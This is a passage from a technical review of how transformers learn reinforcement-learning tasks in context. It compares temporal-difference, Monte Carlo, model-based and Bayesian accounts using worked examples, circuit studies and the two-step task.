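This is close to the Bellman backup that planners use, but it has no discounting, considers only the moves that lead deeper, and uses a single bit in place of a value. Working outward from a newly found reward is also a textbook idea. Prioritised sweeping, a planning method from the 1990s, orders backups by how much they are likely to change the values, so after finding a new reward it works back through the states that lead to it.

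Because the tag is one bit, it gives only the direction of the reward, while a value reflects the reward's distance and size. This may be why the probe for value failed at a distance even though the choices there were good. Tags alone also couldn't help an agent choose between a small reward on one branch and a large one on another.

The network has three layers, so tags that moved one step per layer couldn't travel the six steps to the entrance. They could get there if each layer joined stretches of path that earlier layers had assembled, which could double the reach each time, to two steps, then four, then eight. The network therefore can't be running the rule above exactly as written, with one pass per layer, although it could reach the same answer.

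*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) is a close precedent from a task without rewards. It studies a six-layer transformer trained on 150,000 random trees with 16 nodes each. The prompt listed the tree's connections in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network had to write out the path from the root to the goal. The network got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

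The first layer copies the start of each connection onto the position that holds its end. A probe could barely recover the connection before that layer (an F1 score of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1) and recovered it perfectly afterwards. At the last position in the prompt, the model then starts at the goal and climbs the tree one level per layer, for five levels in total. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of a layer's attention head with its output on a different tree in which the head should find the same node. For paths of up to five connections, performance hardly changed.

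Longer paths require other positions in the prompt to act as working memory. These positions climb from other nodes in parallel, and the last position joins the pieces. That looks a lot like Fang and Rajan's tags, with partial results stored in memory tokens and retrieved at the end. But Brinkmann and colleagues call the procedure backward chaining, a standard search method.

The same goes for an agent trained to play only Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, which Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its training was model-free, but probes found plans in its activations, and changing those plans changed its moves. Its planning resembled a search that runs forward and backward in parallel. The rules of Sokoban are in the agent's weights, so it isn't learning in context, but it shows that a network's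 activations can contain a plan even when neither its design nor its training includes a planner.

The maze mechanism therefore seems better described as planning done early than as a new algorithm. Fang and Rajan are right that it isn't planning at decision time, but textbook planning can also happen earlier. Value iteration, for example, computes its values in advance and then looks them up.

The grid mechanism is harder to reduce to a textbook method. It doesn't spread anything backward from the reward, and it doesn't need a chain of recorded transitions that leads there. Tabular Q-learning and planning with estimated transitions both assume that any state could lead to any other, so they can't use geometry. A Bayesian learner whose prior contained only grids could infer where the places lie and take the shortcut that the other methods miss. The network's choices on grids therefore fit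 the Bayesian account rather well, although Chen and colleagues found that transformers trained with the same kind of label fail exact tests of posterior sampling on bandits.

### How far the result depends on regular tasks

Only 6 of the 127 maze states, the junctions on the path from the entrance to the reward, require a choice between left and right. In the 120 other states that don't hold the reward, the best move is back towards the entrance. A network that always went back would therefore pick the best action in about 95% of states without knowing anything about the reward, but it would never reach the reward from the entrance. Success here can be fairly measured by return but not by accuracy averaged over states. Experiments that block attention also have to be judged at the six junctions, because the network could choose correctly in the 120 other states by always going back.

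A tree also has only one direct route between any two places, so a one-bit tag is enough. If the maze had loops, several routes could lead to the reward, and the tags would not show which was shortest.

Grids tolerate errors in a different way. Suppose there are no walls and the network always moves in the compass direction nearest to its estimate of the angle to the goal. If the goal is straight to the right, the estimate can be off by up to 45 degrees without changing the move. If the goal is up and to the right, two moves are equally good and the margin is wider. A rough estimate is therefore enough for perfect play, but one wall between the agent and the goal could make the same strategy fail.

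Both mechanisms rely on the shape of the environment, which stayed constant in training. The network could therefore store the shape in its weights, but it had to learn the sensory codes from context because they changed every time. Wang and colleagues saw the same division in their value-estimation experiments, where in-context TD did not appear when the dynamics or the features stayed fixed across tasks. A network trained on random connections between states and rewards of different sizes could store much less in advance, and might then have to propagate values in the ordinary way.

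The account in which tags spread from the reward to older memories fits most naturally when memories can attend to one another in both directions. With a causal mask, transitions recorded before the agent finds the reward can't receive a tag at their own positions.

The result stands, but these points limit it to tasks in which the computation has a shortcut, which a transformer trained on such tasks is likely to learn. Fang and Rajan's two mechanisms also show that the same architecture and training objective can produce quite different procedures for different tasks.

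### Several strategies in one network

The mixture hypothesis holds that one network can contain several strategies and that the weight of each depends on the task, the length of the context or the diversity of the training data. The most careful experiments are on prediction tasks, where researchers can write down every candidate strategy exactly.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, which are Markov decision processes without actions or rewards. Predicting the next state is half of what a model-based learner does. Before training, the researchers fixed a set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, and they drew each 512-step training sequence from one of them. They then tested the network on sequences from the same chains and from new ones.

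They considered four strategies, which differ in the statistics they use and in where the transition probabilities come from. A retrieval strategy works out which of the training chains probably produced the sequence, then predicts with the stored probabilities of those chains. An inference strategy ignores the training chains and estimates everything from the sequence. Each comes in a weak version, which counts only how often each state occurs, and a strong version, which counts pairs of neighbouring states. The strong version of inference predicts that state $j$ follows state $i$ with probability

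$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{1 + N(i,j)}{10 + N(i)},$$

where $N(i)$ is the number of past visits to $i$ and $N(i,j)$ the number that led to $j$. If 8 of 20 visits led to $j$, the prediction is 9/30, or 0.30. The extra counts come from a uniform prior over transition probabilities.

Retrieval needs less context than inference because picking out one of 64 chains takes 6 bits of information, while inference requires estimating 90 independent probabilities. On a chain that wasn't in the training set, however, retrieval keeps using the wrong probabilities.

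To find out which strategy a network was using, Park and colleagues shuffled the sequences, which destroys the pairs but leaves the state counts alone. They also checked whether the network's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training chains than to a fresh random set. Finally, they looked for the weighted average of the four strategies that best matched the network's output,

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_{\text{model}} - \sum_a w_a\, p_a\big)^2\Big], \qquad w_a \ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a = 1,$$

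with $p_a$ the prediction of strategy $a$. The fits were almost perfect.

With 64 training chains, the weights changed during training. The network began by counting states, then switched to inference from pairs, and after about 1,000 steps drifted towards retrieval from pairs. Its predictions on new chains got better and then worse. The weights predicted this rise and fall even though the researchers fitted them only on sequences from the training chains, which is a good reason to take the weights seriously.

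Network size also mattered. A network with vectors four times as long needed 16 times as many training chains before it used inference from pairs. Park and colleagues suggest that larger networks memorise the training chains sooner, which makes inference less likely to take over. A larger network may therefore use a different strategy from a smaller one trained on the same data.

### Separate circuits

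Even if a weighted average of four procedures fits the outputs, the network might run a single procedure whose results fall between theirs. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the procedures themselves in the same kind of task. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the prediction changed. The connections that affected the prediction formed a different circuit for each strategy.

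The circuit for inference from pairs uses both attention layers. In the first, each position collects the state that came just before it. In the second, the current position finds earlier occurrences of its own state and averages the states that followed. A transformer could use this lookup to estimate $\hat P$ for planning. Interpretability researchers call the second part an induction head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) found that such heads in language models behave much like an established model of how people recall lists of words.

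In retrieval from pairs, the network instead turns each neighbouring pair into a vector and averages the vectors over the whole sequence. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and a later part of the network combines it with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A, the network predicted according to chain B.

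A linear decoder recovered the probability of each training chain from the task vectors better than it recovered the pair counts. So in its retrieval phase, this network seems to represent something like a posterior over tasks, as the Bayesian account would predict of its internal quantities. But this posterior covers only the tasks in the training set, and the network generalises poorly to chains outside that set.

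The experiment also shows how networks with the same training data can end up with different algorithms. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on about 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed the induction head early, others never did, and hardly any fell in between. The researchers describe this as a race between inference and memorisation. The number of chains needed for inference to win roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the inference circuit, and rose tenfold when they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of the chain.

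Random seeds affect search circuits too. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) traced the paths that each layer joined and concluded that one trained network searched backward from the goal, while in another, two layers seemed to work backward and two forward. A finding about one network's algorithm may not hold for a network trained the same way with a different seed.

### What sets the weights

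The circuit that learns fastest tends to dominate at first, but it may not persist. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues' networks first used inference, then switched to retrieval as training continued. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that context-based and weight-based strategies can help each other form as well as compete, and that changing the training data can make the context-based strategy persist.

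Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a formula for this trade-off. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor $M$, which knows the training tasks, and a generalising predictor $G$, which knows only the distribution those tasks came from. The weight on $M$ is $\sigma(\eta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

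$$\eta = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much better $M$ predicts the training data, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. The three free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is not the discount factor. The two predictors have equal weight at $\eta = 0$, and the memorising one has a weight of 0.88 at $\eta = 2$.

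Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later the better fit outweighs the penalty, unless there are so many training tasks that the penalty for storing them is too large. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks: guessing the contents of urns, linear regression and classification. With its three parameters fitted to 11 training runs per setting, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including in training conditions not used for the fit. The average $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression.

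In this formula, the weights depend on training and stay fixed afterward, so a frozen network doesn't switch strategies as its context grows. However, Park and colleagues report that changing only the context length can change which algorithm best describes the output. This could happen without the network switching strategies, because the predictions of $M$ and $G$ themselves change as evidence accumulates. There is therefore much stronger evidence that training diversity determines which strategy a network uses than that a network reweights strategies within a single prompt.

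None of these networks received rewards or chose actions. A similar study of reinforcement learning would fit weights to the predictions of a temporal-difference learner, a Monte Carlo learner, a planner and a posterior sampler, then look for a separate circuit for each. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

Such a study would have to guard against a mixture that fits too easily. With two slot machines, each decision is described by one number, the probability of playing B. If a Thompson sampler gives 0.70, a slower learner gives 0.50 and the network gives 0.62, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the network's probability exactly, whatever the network is doing. The mixture can be tested only by checking whether weights fitted to some records predict the choices in others, as Park and colleagues' weights did for chains that the network had never seen.

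## Why the accounts predict nearly the same behaviour

A mixture of textbook procedures can easily fit a network's choices, partly because the procedures often agree. On slot machines, the temporal-difference, Monte Carlo and model-based accounts are almost the same calculation. In tasks with more states, their estimates usually converge as the record of experience grows. An account can therefore match a network's choices and still be wrong about how the network computes them.

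### In a bandit, only the weights on past rewards differ

A bandit has no later states, so the TD error is just the reward minus the current estimate. The complete return that a Monte Carlo method waits for is the reward of that one play. A fitted model contains one average payout per machine and leaves nothing to plan. The Rescorla-Wagner update, with a learning rate that can change from play to play, covers all three:

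$$V_n = V_{n-1} + \alpha_n\,(r_n - V_{n-1}),$$

where $r_n$ is the reward on the $n$th play of a machine and $\alpha_n$ is the learning rate for that play. Sutton and Barto (2018) show in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a rate of $1/n$ gives the plain average of the rewards. A constant rate gives

$$V_n = (1-\alpha)^n V_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\,r_i,$$

which is also a weighted average, but one that favours recent plays. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 plays, the newest reward has a weight of 0.1, the oldest has 0.014, and the starting estimate $V_0$ still has 0.12.

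A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a machine's payout rate expects a payout rate of $(w+1)/(n+2)$ after $w$ wins in $n$ plays. The incremental value update gives the same estimate if $V_0$ is 0.5 and the learning rate on play $n$ is $1/(n+2)$. The prior has the same effect as two imaginary plays, one won and one lost, and its influence fades as real plays accumulate.

Suppose machine A has produced 3 wins in 10 plays and machine B 13 in 20. The table gives each method's estimates, with the constant-rate estimates calculated as if the wins were evenly spaced.

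| Method | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (Monte Carlo, fitted model, or TD with rate $1/n$) | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| TD with a constant rate of 0.1, starting from 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Every method favours B by a wide margin. The remaining gaps are small compared with chance variation, since an average over 20 plays of a machine that pays 65% of the time is typically off by about 0.11. With more plays, the average and the Bayesian estimate both approach the true rate, while the constant-rate estimate keeps fluctuating about as much as an average of 19 plays would. A smaller learning rate brings it closer to the others, provided there are enough plays for the starting value to have little effect.

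An estimate also doesn't determine a choice, which gives researchers one more thing to adjust. After the record above, Thompson sampling with uniform priors plays B 96% of the time. A learner that knows only the two averages might choose B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V_B-V_A)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours the better estimate. With $\beta$ at about 9, it also plays B 96% of the time. Researchers normally fit $\beta$ to the choices, so on records like this one the two learners look identical. They come apart when the record grows and the averages stay put. If every count in the example doubles, Thompson sampling plays B more than 99% of the time, but the other learner stays at 96%.

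### Eight episodes and three answers

Sutton and Barto use a record of eight episodes to show what changes once there are later states. The episodes come from an unknown process with two states, A and B, and no discounting. One episode starts in A, moves to B with no reward, and ends there with no reward. Six start in B and end at once with a reward of 1. The last starts in B and ends with no reward.

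The observer has seen B eight times, and six of those visits gave a reward of 1, so B seems to be worth 6/8, or 0.75. The estimate for A depends on the method. A Monte Carlo method estimates 0, because the only return recorded from A was 0. A fitted model estimates 0.75, because the only recorded step from A led to B without a reward, which makes A worth as much as B. Batch TD, which replays the whole record until its estimates stop changing, also gives 0.75.

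The Monte Carlo answer fits the data better, because it predicts the single return from A exactly. Sutton and Barto nevertheless expect 0.75 to do better on future episodes if the process is Markov, meaning that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Their chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* also describes a commuter who has driven home many times and then moves to a new office, but still joins the motorway at the same place. Suppose the first drive from the new office takes 10 minutes to the motorway and then, because of a jam, 60 minutes instead of the usual 25. Monte Carlo predicts 70 minutes for the next drive, while TD adds the 10 minutes to the usual 25 and predicts 35.

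They also report a simulation on a line of five states. The agent steps left or right at random and earns a reward of 1 only if it leaves at the right-hand end. Batch TD had a lower average error than batch Monte Carlo throughout the 100 episodes.

A Bayesian's answer depends on the prior. Suppose it has a uniform prior over B's payout rate and another over the probability that A leads to B. It knows that A itself pays nothing and that the episode otherwise ends there. The estimates are

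$$v(B) = \frac{6+1}{8+2} = 0.70, \qquad v(A) = \frac{1+1}{1+2}\times 0.70 \approx 0.47.$$

The only observed step from A leads to B, so the fitted model gives that transition a probability of 1, while the Bayesian learner still gives a probability of 1/3 to A ending the episode. If the Bayesian learner already knew that A always leads to B, it would value A at 0.70, close to the batch TD estimate.

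Even these large differences would often not show in behaviour. Suppose the agent can either enter A or take a fixed payment. If the payment is 0.9, every method takes it. At 0.6, the Monte Carlo learner and the Bayesian take it, while batch TD and the planner enter A. At 0.2, only the Monte Carlo learner takes it. Batch TD and the planner make the same choice at every payment.

The disagreement about A also shrinks with more data. Suppose the fitted model is the true process and the record is 100 times as long, with 100 visits to A and 800 to B. The Monte Carlo estimate for A will typically miss 0.75 by about 0.04. The batch TD estimate will typically miss by about 0.015, which is smaller because TD also uses the 700 episodes that began in B. The Bayesian estimate will be within about 0.01 of TD's.

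### Why batch TD gives the fitted model's values

The agreement between batch TD and the fitted model is a general result. With one feature per state, batch TD stops changing its estimates when the TD errors on all recorded steps out of each state add up to zero:

$$\sum_{t:\,S_t=s}\big(R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(s)\big)=0.$$

Dividing by the number of visits to $s$ turns the sum into averages:

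$$V(s)=\hat r(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\,V(s').$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the average rewards and transition frequencies that make up the fitted model. The equation is the fitted model's Bellman equation, and with a discount factor below 1 it has exactly one solution. Sutton and Barto call that solution the certainty-equivalence estimate because it treats the fitted model as certainly correct. Batch TD converges to it from any starting estimates if the learning rate is small enough.

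The fitted model includes the agent's own behaviour, which can matter when the record is short. Suppose a policy goes left or right with equal probability, left pays 1 and right pays nothing, and the record contains three lefts and one right. Batch TD values the state at 0.75, whereas a planner that knows the policy would value it at 0.5. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) refines the certainty-equivalence result to account for this kind of error and proposes a version of batch TD that reduces it.

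When states share features, the counterpart is least-squares TD, which Bradtke and Barto (1996) introduced in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*. It needs no learning rate. It adds up two quantities over the record and solves for the value weights directly:

$$w = H^{-1}b,\qquad H=\sum_t \phi_t(\phi_t-\gamma\phi_{t+1})^\top,\qquad b=\sum_t \phi_t R_{t+1}.$$

Boyan (2002), in *Technical Update*, shows that this is a model-based method in disguise. With one feature per state, $b$ holds the total reward received on leaving each state, and $H$ is the table of visit counts minus the discounted table of transition counts. For the eight episodes, the equations are

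$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 8\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}v(A)\\ v(B)\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0\\ 6\end{bmatrix}.$$

The bottom row gives 0.75 for B, and the top row makes A equal to B.

Boyan extends the method to TD($\lambda$). At $\lambda = 1$, the Monte Carlo end, the formula still solves a fitted model, but in that model every state leads straight to the end of the episode and gives the whole return as its reward. A Monte Carlo method can therefore be seen as planning too, with a model that leaves out the intermediate steps. Fitted to the eight episodes, that model has A ending immediately with a reward of 0.

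With fewer features than states, least-squares TD solves a compressed version of the model. Boyan notes that the result generally differs from the best fit to the full model's values, except in the Monte Carlo case. The equivalence with model-based planning is therefore weaker in the setting where training produced in-context TD, because ten states shared four features. A planner with a separate entry for each state would generally have given different values.

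Ordinary TD can also be slow to reach the answer. Boyan compared it with least-squares TD on a chain of 13 states, using six learning-rate schedules and six values of $\lambda$. Least-squares TD reached a good approximation in fewer episodes than TD did under any schedule. Most of TD's disadvantage there comes from using each episode once and then discarding it. In-context TD reuses the record at every layer, but the number of layers limits how many passes it can make.

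### How depth changes the answer

Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write out what a limited number of updates produces. If the estimates start at zero, every state appears in the record, and each update averages the TD errors separately for each state, then after $L$ updates

$$\hat v_L=\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}(\gamma\hat P)^j\,\hat r.$$

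The right-hand side is what a planner would get by looking $L$ steps ahead in the fitted model and ignoring everything after that. With one update per layer, the planning horizon therefore equals the number of layers.

On the eight episodes, one such layer assigns B a value of 0.75 and A a value of 0, which are their average rewards. Two layers assign 0.75 to both. When tested on A, a one-layer network would therefore give the Monte Carlo answer and a two-layer network would give the model-based answer, although both run TD.

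The match with Monte Carlo at one layer is partly a coincidence. Monte Carlo values A at 0 because the episode from A ended without a reward, while the one-layer network does so because the step out of A gave no reward. If that episode had ended with a reward of 1, Monte Carlo would value A at 1, the one-layer network would still value it at 0, and a two-layer network would value it at 7/8.

Averaging separately for each state needs extra machinery. The network of Wang and colleagues, which performs one TD update per layer, instead divides by the total number of transitions and applies one learning rate to every state. Only one of the nine transitions in the record leaves A, and the other eight leave B, so the estimate for A changes slowly. With a learning rate of 1, each layer closes one ninth of the gap between the estimates for A and B.

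| Procedure | Value of B | Value of A |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fitted model, or batch TD run until it settles | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bayesian with uniform priors | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| TD with per-state averaging, 1 layer | 0.75 | 0 |
| TD with per-state averaging, 2 layers | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TD with one learning rate, 2 layers | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| TD with one learning rate, 10 layers | 0.75 | 0.49 |
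| TD with one learning rate, 30 layers | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On this record, the ten-layer network's value for A is within 0.02 of the Bayesian's, although the network has no prior and represents no probabilities. The network's value is low because it has only ten layers, while the Bayesian's is low because it has seen only one step from A. The two values would differ more if the network had more layers, or if the record had more visits to A and the same number to B.

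### What the pretraining loss leaves open

The depth argument applies most directly to the 30-layer networks in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their training prompts contained an exact model, so each layer with the in-context TD weights amounts to one step of planning. At test time, the networks instead received sampled transitions from new tasks, and the error of their value estimates fell as the context grew. The same weights therefore plan when the prompt contains exact probabilities and do temporal-difference learning when it contains samples.

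The paper proves that these weights minimise the loss under both TD and Monte Carlo pretraining. In the proof, the loss is the size of the average training update, which is a product of the network's prediction error and the gradient of its output. With the TD weights, the error shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^L$ for $L$ layers and the gradient grows no faster than about $L^2$, so their product goes to zero as the depth goes to infinity.

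This bound is loose for finite networks. With a discount factor of 0.9, its leading term is larger at 30 layers than at one layer, and it falls below its one-layer value only beyond about 75 layers. The evidence about 30-layer networks therefore comes from the experiments.

The two kinds of training share a minimum because the average Monte Carlo return from a state is its true value, and so is the average one-step target once the estimate for the next state is right. Any network that outputs the true values therefore brings both losses to zero, whatever algorithm it uses internally. A planner that solved the equations exactly would minimise the losses as well as in-context TD does. So the theorem shows that the TD weights are one of the best solutions, but it doesn't explain why training leads to them rather than the others.

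### Different weights with the same output

Wang and colleagues prove that two different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. In a one-layer network, the output stays the same when they zero the next-state block of $Q$, the block that acts on the features of the next state. The value estimates start at zero, so every TD error in the only update equals the reward, and the features of the next state have no effect.

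The simpler matrix is the one that training found in one-layer networks. What such a network computes for a query state $q$ is

$$\hat v(q)=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i R_{i+1}\,\phi(S_i)^\top\phi(q),$$

a sum of past rewards, weighted by how much each state resembles the query. This is one step of TD from zero. It is equally one step of fitting a model of immediate rewards, or a Monte Carlo update with the discount factor set to zero. Nothing in the weights or the outputs could favour one description, because no bootstrapping takes place.

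In the last layer of a deeper network, the next-state block also has no effect on the answer, because the network reads its answer only from the query column, which has zeros where the next state's features would be. If each layer has its own weights, training therefore doesn't push that block toward any particular value. This probably explains part of the fading that Wang and colleagues saw in the deeper layers of networks with separate weights, but it can't explain fading in the middle layers.

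Zhao and colleagues built a network that differs much more from in-context TD but gives the same results. Its first attention heads count the transitions between each pair of states and total the rewards, then divide by the number of visits to get $\hat P$ and $\hat r$. The network discards the raw transitions, compresses the fitted model further, and runs one update per layer on the compressed model. Its value estimates exactly equal those of batch TD with per-state averaging, for every state and at every depth. No behavioural test could therefore distinguish the two procedures, even though one uses a fitted model and the other uses the raw transitions at each update.

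The internal differences are large. For a record of 2,000 transitions among 24 states, Zhao and colleagues' network keeps about 2.5 kilobytes of task data, while the original construction keeps 383. A probe for transition counts would succeed in the early stages of Zhao and colleagues' network, and the raw transitions could be removed after those stages without harm, whereas removing them from Wang and colleagues' network would destroy the estimate. The researchers wrote the compression stage by hand, so it is evidence of what a transformer can do, but training might never produce it.

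A common reason for distinguishing TD from model-based methods is that TD needs less memory. Sutton and Barto point out that a fitted model of $n$ states can need memory on the order of $n^2$, while TD needs only $n$ numbers. For the 81 squares of Dark Room, that is 6,561 entries compared with 81. A textbook TD learner saves this memory by discarding each transition after using it, but a transformer keeps the entire record in its input. Running TD over that record and solving a model fitted to it are therefore two ways of using the same information.

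### Where the accounts part

The accounts can disagree most when records are short, as the single visit to A shows. A second visit that ended with a reward would raise the Monte Carlo estimate of A's value from 0 to 0.5, and the batch TD estimate only from 0.75 to 7/9, or about 0.78. In-context experiments often have short records, so the accounts can differ there even if they would agree after 100 episodes. But researchers then have only a few noisy choices with which to tell the accounts apart.

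Shallow networks look ahead only a few steps. After $L$ updates with per-state averaging, the estimate can differ from the fitted model's value by up to $\gamma^L$ times the largest value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and three layers, that is 73% of the largest value. A three-layer TD network and a full planner should assign different values to any state whose rewards lie more than three steps away. They may still choose the same actions if the nearby rewards favour the right one.

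A weak prior soon stops mattering, but a strong one can keep affecting the estimates however much data arrives. Suppose a network was trained only on tasks in which B pays either 90% or 10% of the time. After six wins in eight visits, the posterior odds are 6,561 to 1 for the higher rate, so a Bayesian learner values B at 0.90, while the other methods all estimate 0.75. If the true rate is 0.75, more data will make the Bayesian learner surer of 0.90. A TD learner's starting estimates can also carry expectations from training. Sutton and Barto describe initial values as an easy way to supply prior knowledge, but data gradually override them, so they can't rule out a payout rate.

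Monte Carlo has an advantage if states don't contain everything relevant. For example, B might give no reward whenever the agent arrives from A, for reasons the record doesn't show. The correct value of A is then 0, and batch TD, the fitted model and the Bayesian above all get it wrong because they assume that the reward from B doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. Sutton and Barto suggest that Monte Carlo methods may suffer less from violations of the Markov property because they don't bootstrap.

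A transformer can adjust to a changed reward using only TD updates, although success at this usually counts as evidence for a model. Suppose eight episodes start in A and pass through B, and six of them give a reward of 1 in B. Then 24 more episodes start in B and give no reward. A Monte Carlo learner still values A at 0.75, because it has no new return from there. A textbook TD learner that processes each step once also leaves its estimate for A unchanged until it visits A again. A model-based learner estimates that B gives a reward on 6 of 32 visits, so it values both states at about 0.19. In-context TD reads the entire record at every layer, so with per-state averaging and two layers it also values A at about 0.19.

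A change in the transitions has a similar effect. If A led to B eight times and has since led to an unrewarding state C eight times, both the fitted model and batch TD ignore the change, treat B and C as equally likely, and give A half the value of B. A Bayesian learner trained on tasks that often changed halfway through would give the recent transitions more weight, and a TD learner could do the same.

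Monte Carlo's predictions differ most from those of the other accounts on routes that the agent has never travelled from end to end, because batch TD joins steps from different episodes, as a planner does. In-context TD can do this only if the transformer has enough layers to cover the route. A task designer can therefore choose which accounts should disagree by controlling the length of the route, the number of layers and the order of the episodes, and most tasks built to separate the accounts work this way.

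## Tasks designed to separate the accounts

The best-known task of this kind, the two-step task, comes from research on people. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced it to test whether people repeat whatever earned a reward or plan using knowledge of where each action leads. The two ways of learning lead to opposite choices after certain trials.

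### One trial of the two-step task

In the first step of each trial, the participant picks one of two symbols, called left and right here. Left leads to a red room on 70% of trials and to a blue room on the other 30%, and right does the reverse. Reaching the more likely room is called a common transition, and reaching the other is called a rare transition. In the second step, the participant picks one of two options in the room and wins either money or nothing. Each option's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, but the 70/30 split never changes.

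On the informative trials, the participant picks left, reaches the blue room by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner credits left with the win and picks it again. A model-based learner now values the blue room more, so it switches to right, which leads there more reliably.

To keep the sums short, suppose that each room has only one option, every estimate starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The model-free learner raises its estimate for left to 0.75 and leaves right at 0.5. The planner raises the value of the blue room to 0.75, leaves the red room at 0.5, and computes

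$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675.$$

The table shows how often each learner would pick left again if both turn values into choices using the rule from the previous section with $\beta = 5$.

| What followed the choice of left | Model-free learner picks left again | Planner picks left again |
|---|---|---|
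| common transition, win | 78% | 62% |
| rare transition, win | 78% | 38% |
| common transition, no win | 22% | 38% |
| rare transition, no win | 22% | 62% |

The model-free learner responds only to the win, but for the planner the effect of a win depends on the transition. Researchers usually measure how model-based someone is by the size of this interaction between reward and transition.

The model-free learner in the table is a Monte Carlo learner, because it credits the first choice with the final reward. TD(0) would instead move the estimate for left towards the value that the blue room had before the win. That value was also 0.5, so the estimate would not change after one trial, and TD(0) would pick left half the time. The win would raise the estimate for left only the next time left led to the blue room.

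Daw and colleagues' 17 participants each played 201 trials and showed both patterns. They repeated a first choice more often after a win, and the effect of winning also depended on the transition. In a model that mixed the two kinds of learner, the median weight was 39% on planning and 61% on model-free learning.

### What networks did on it

The 2016 recurrent-network experiments that produced the early bandit results also included a version of the two-step task. Each symbol led to its usual room 75% of the time. One room gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and the better room was chosen at random for each episode. With its weights frozen, the network showed the choice pattern expected of a model-based planner, although a model-free algorithm had trained it.

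Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, presented the task to GPT-3 as a story. The player boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, arrives at the chosen planet 70% of the time, and trades with an alien for treasure or junk. In 200 runs of 20 rounds, GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its choice of ship after a rare transition that ended in treasure and somewhat more likely to repeat it after one that ended in junk, as a model-based planner would be.

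Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, gave the same story to 35 language models and scored each by the size of the interaction. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person. For five models, asking for written step-by-step reasoning raised the score by an average of 65%, and asking the model to state the key principles first raised it by 119%. A model that reasons in writing can do its planning in the text, so these gains are weak evidence about what a single forward pass computes.

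All these models date from 2023 or earlier. There are few results on how the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 play the original task, although researchers have given Llama a variant with deterministic transitions to study its activations. Other recent work trains language models to predict people's choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), for example, fine-tunes models on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments that includes the two-step task. A good score there means that a model predicts people well, not that it is good at earning rewards.

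### A habit that looks like a plan

The main objection to the two-step task is that a model-free learner with a richer state representation can produce the same choice pattern as a model-based planner. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) demonstrated this with two simulated learners.

One model-free learner treats the result of the last trial as part of its current state. The result can be a win or a loss in the red or the blue room, and for each of these four cases the learner keeps separate estimates for left and right. Ordinary model-free learning then leads it to fixed habits, such as picking right after a win in the blue room and left after a loss there. If it picks left, lands in the blue room and wins, it picks right next, as a planner would, although it has no representation of where right leads.

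The other learner assumes that one room is currently the good one, tracks the probability that each room is the good one, and has one habit for each case. Suppose the good room gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each room. A win in the blue room raises the probability that blue is the good room to 0.80. If the rooms swap roles on 2% of trials, the probability at the next choice is 0.79, so the learner picks right. Akam and colleagues call this a latent-state learner. It is also a Bayesian learner that considers only two possible tasks.

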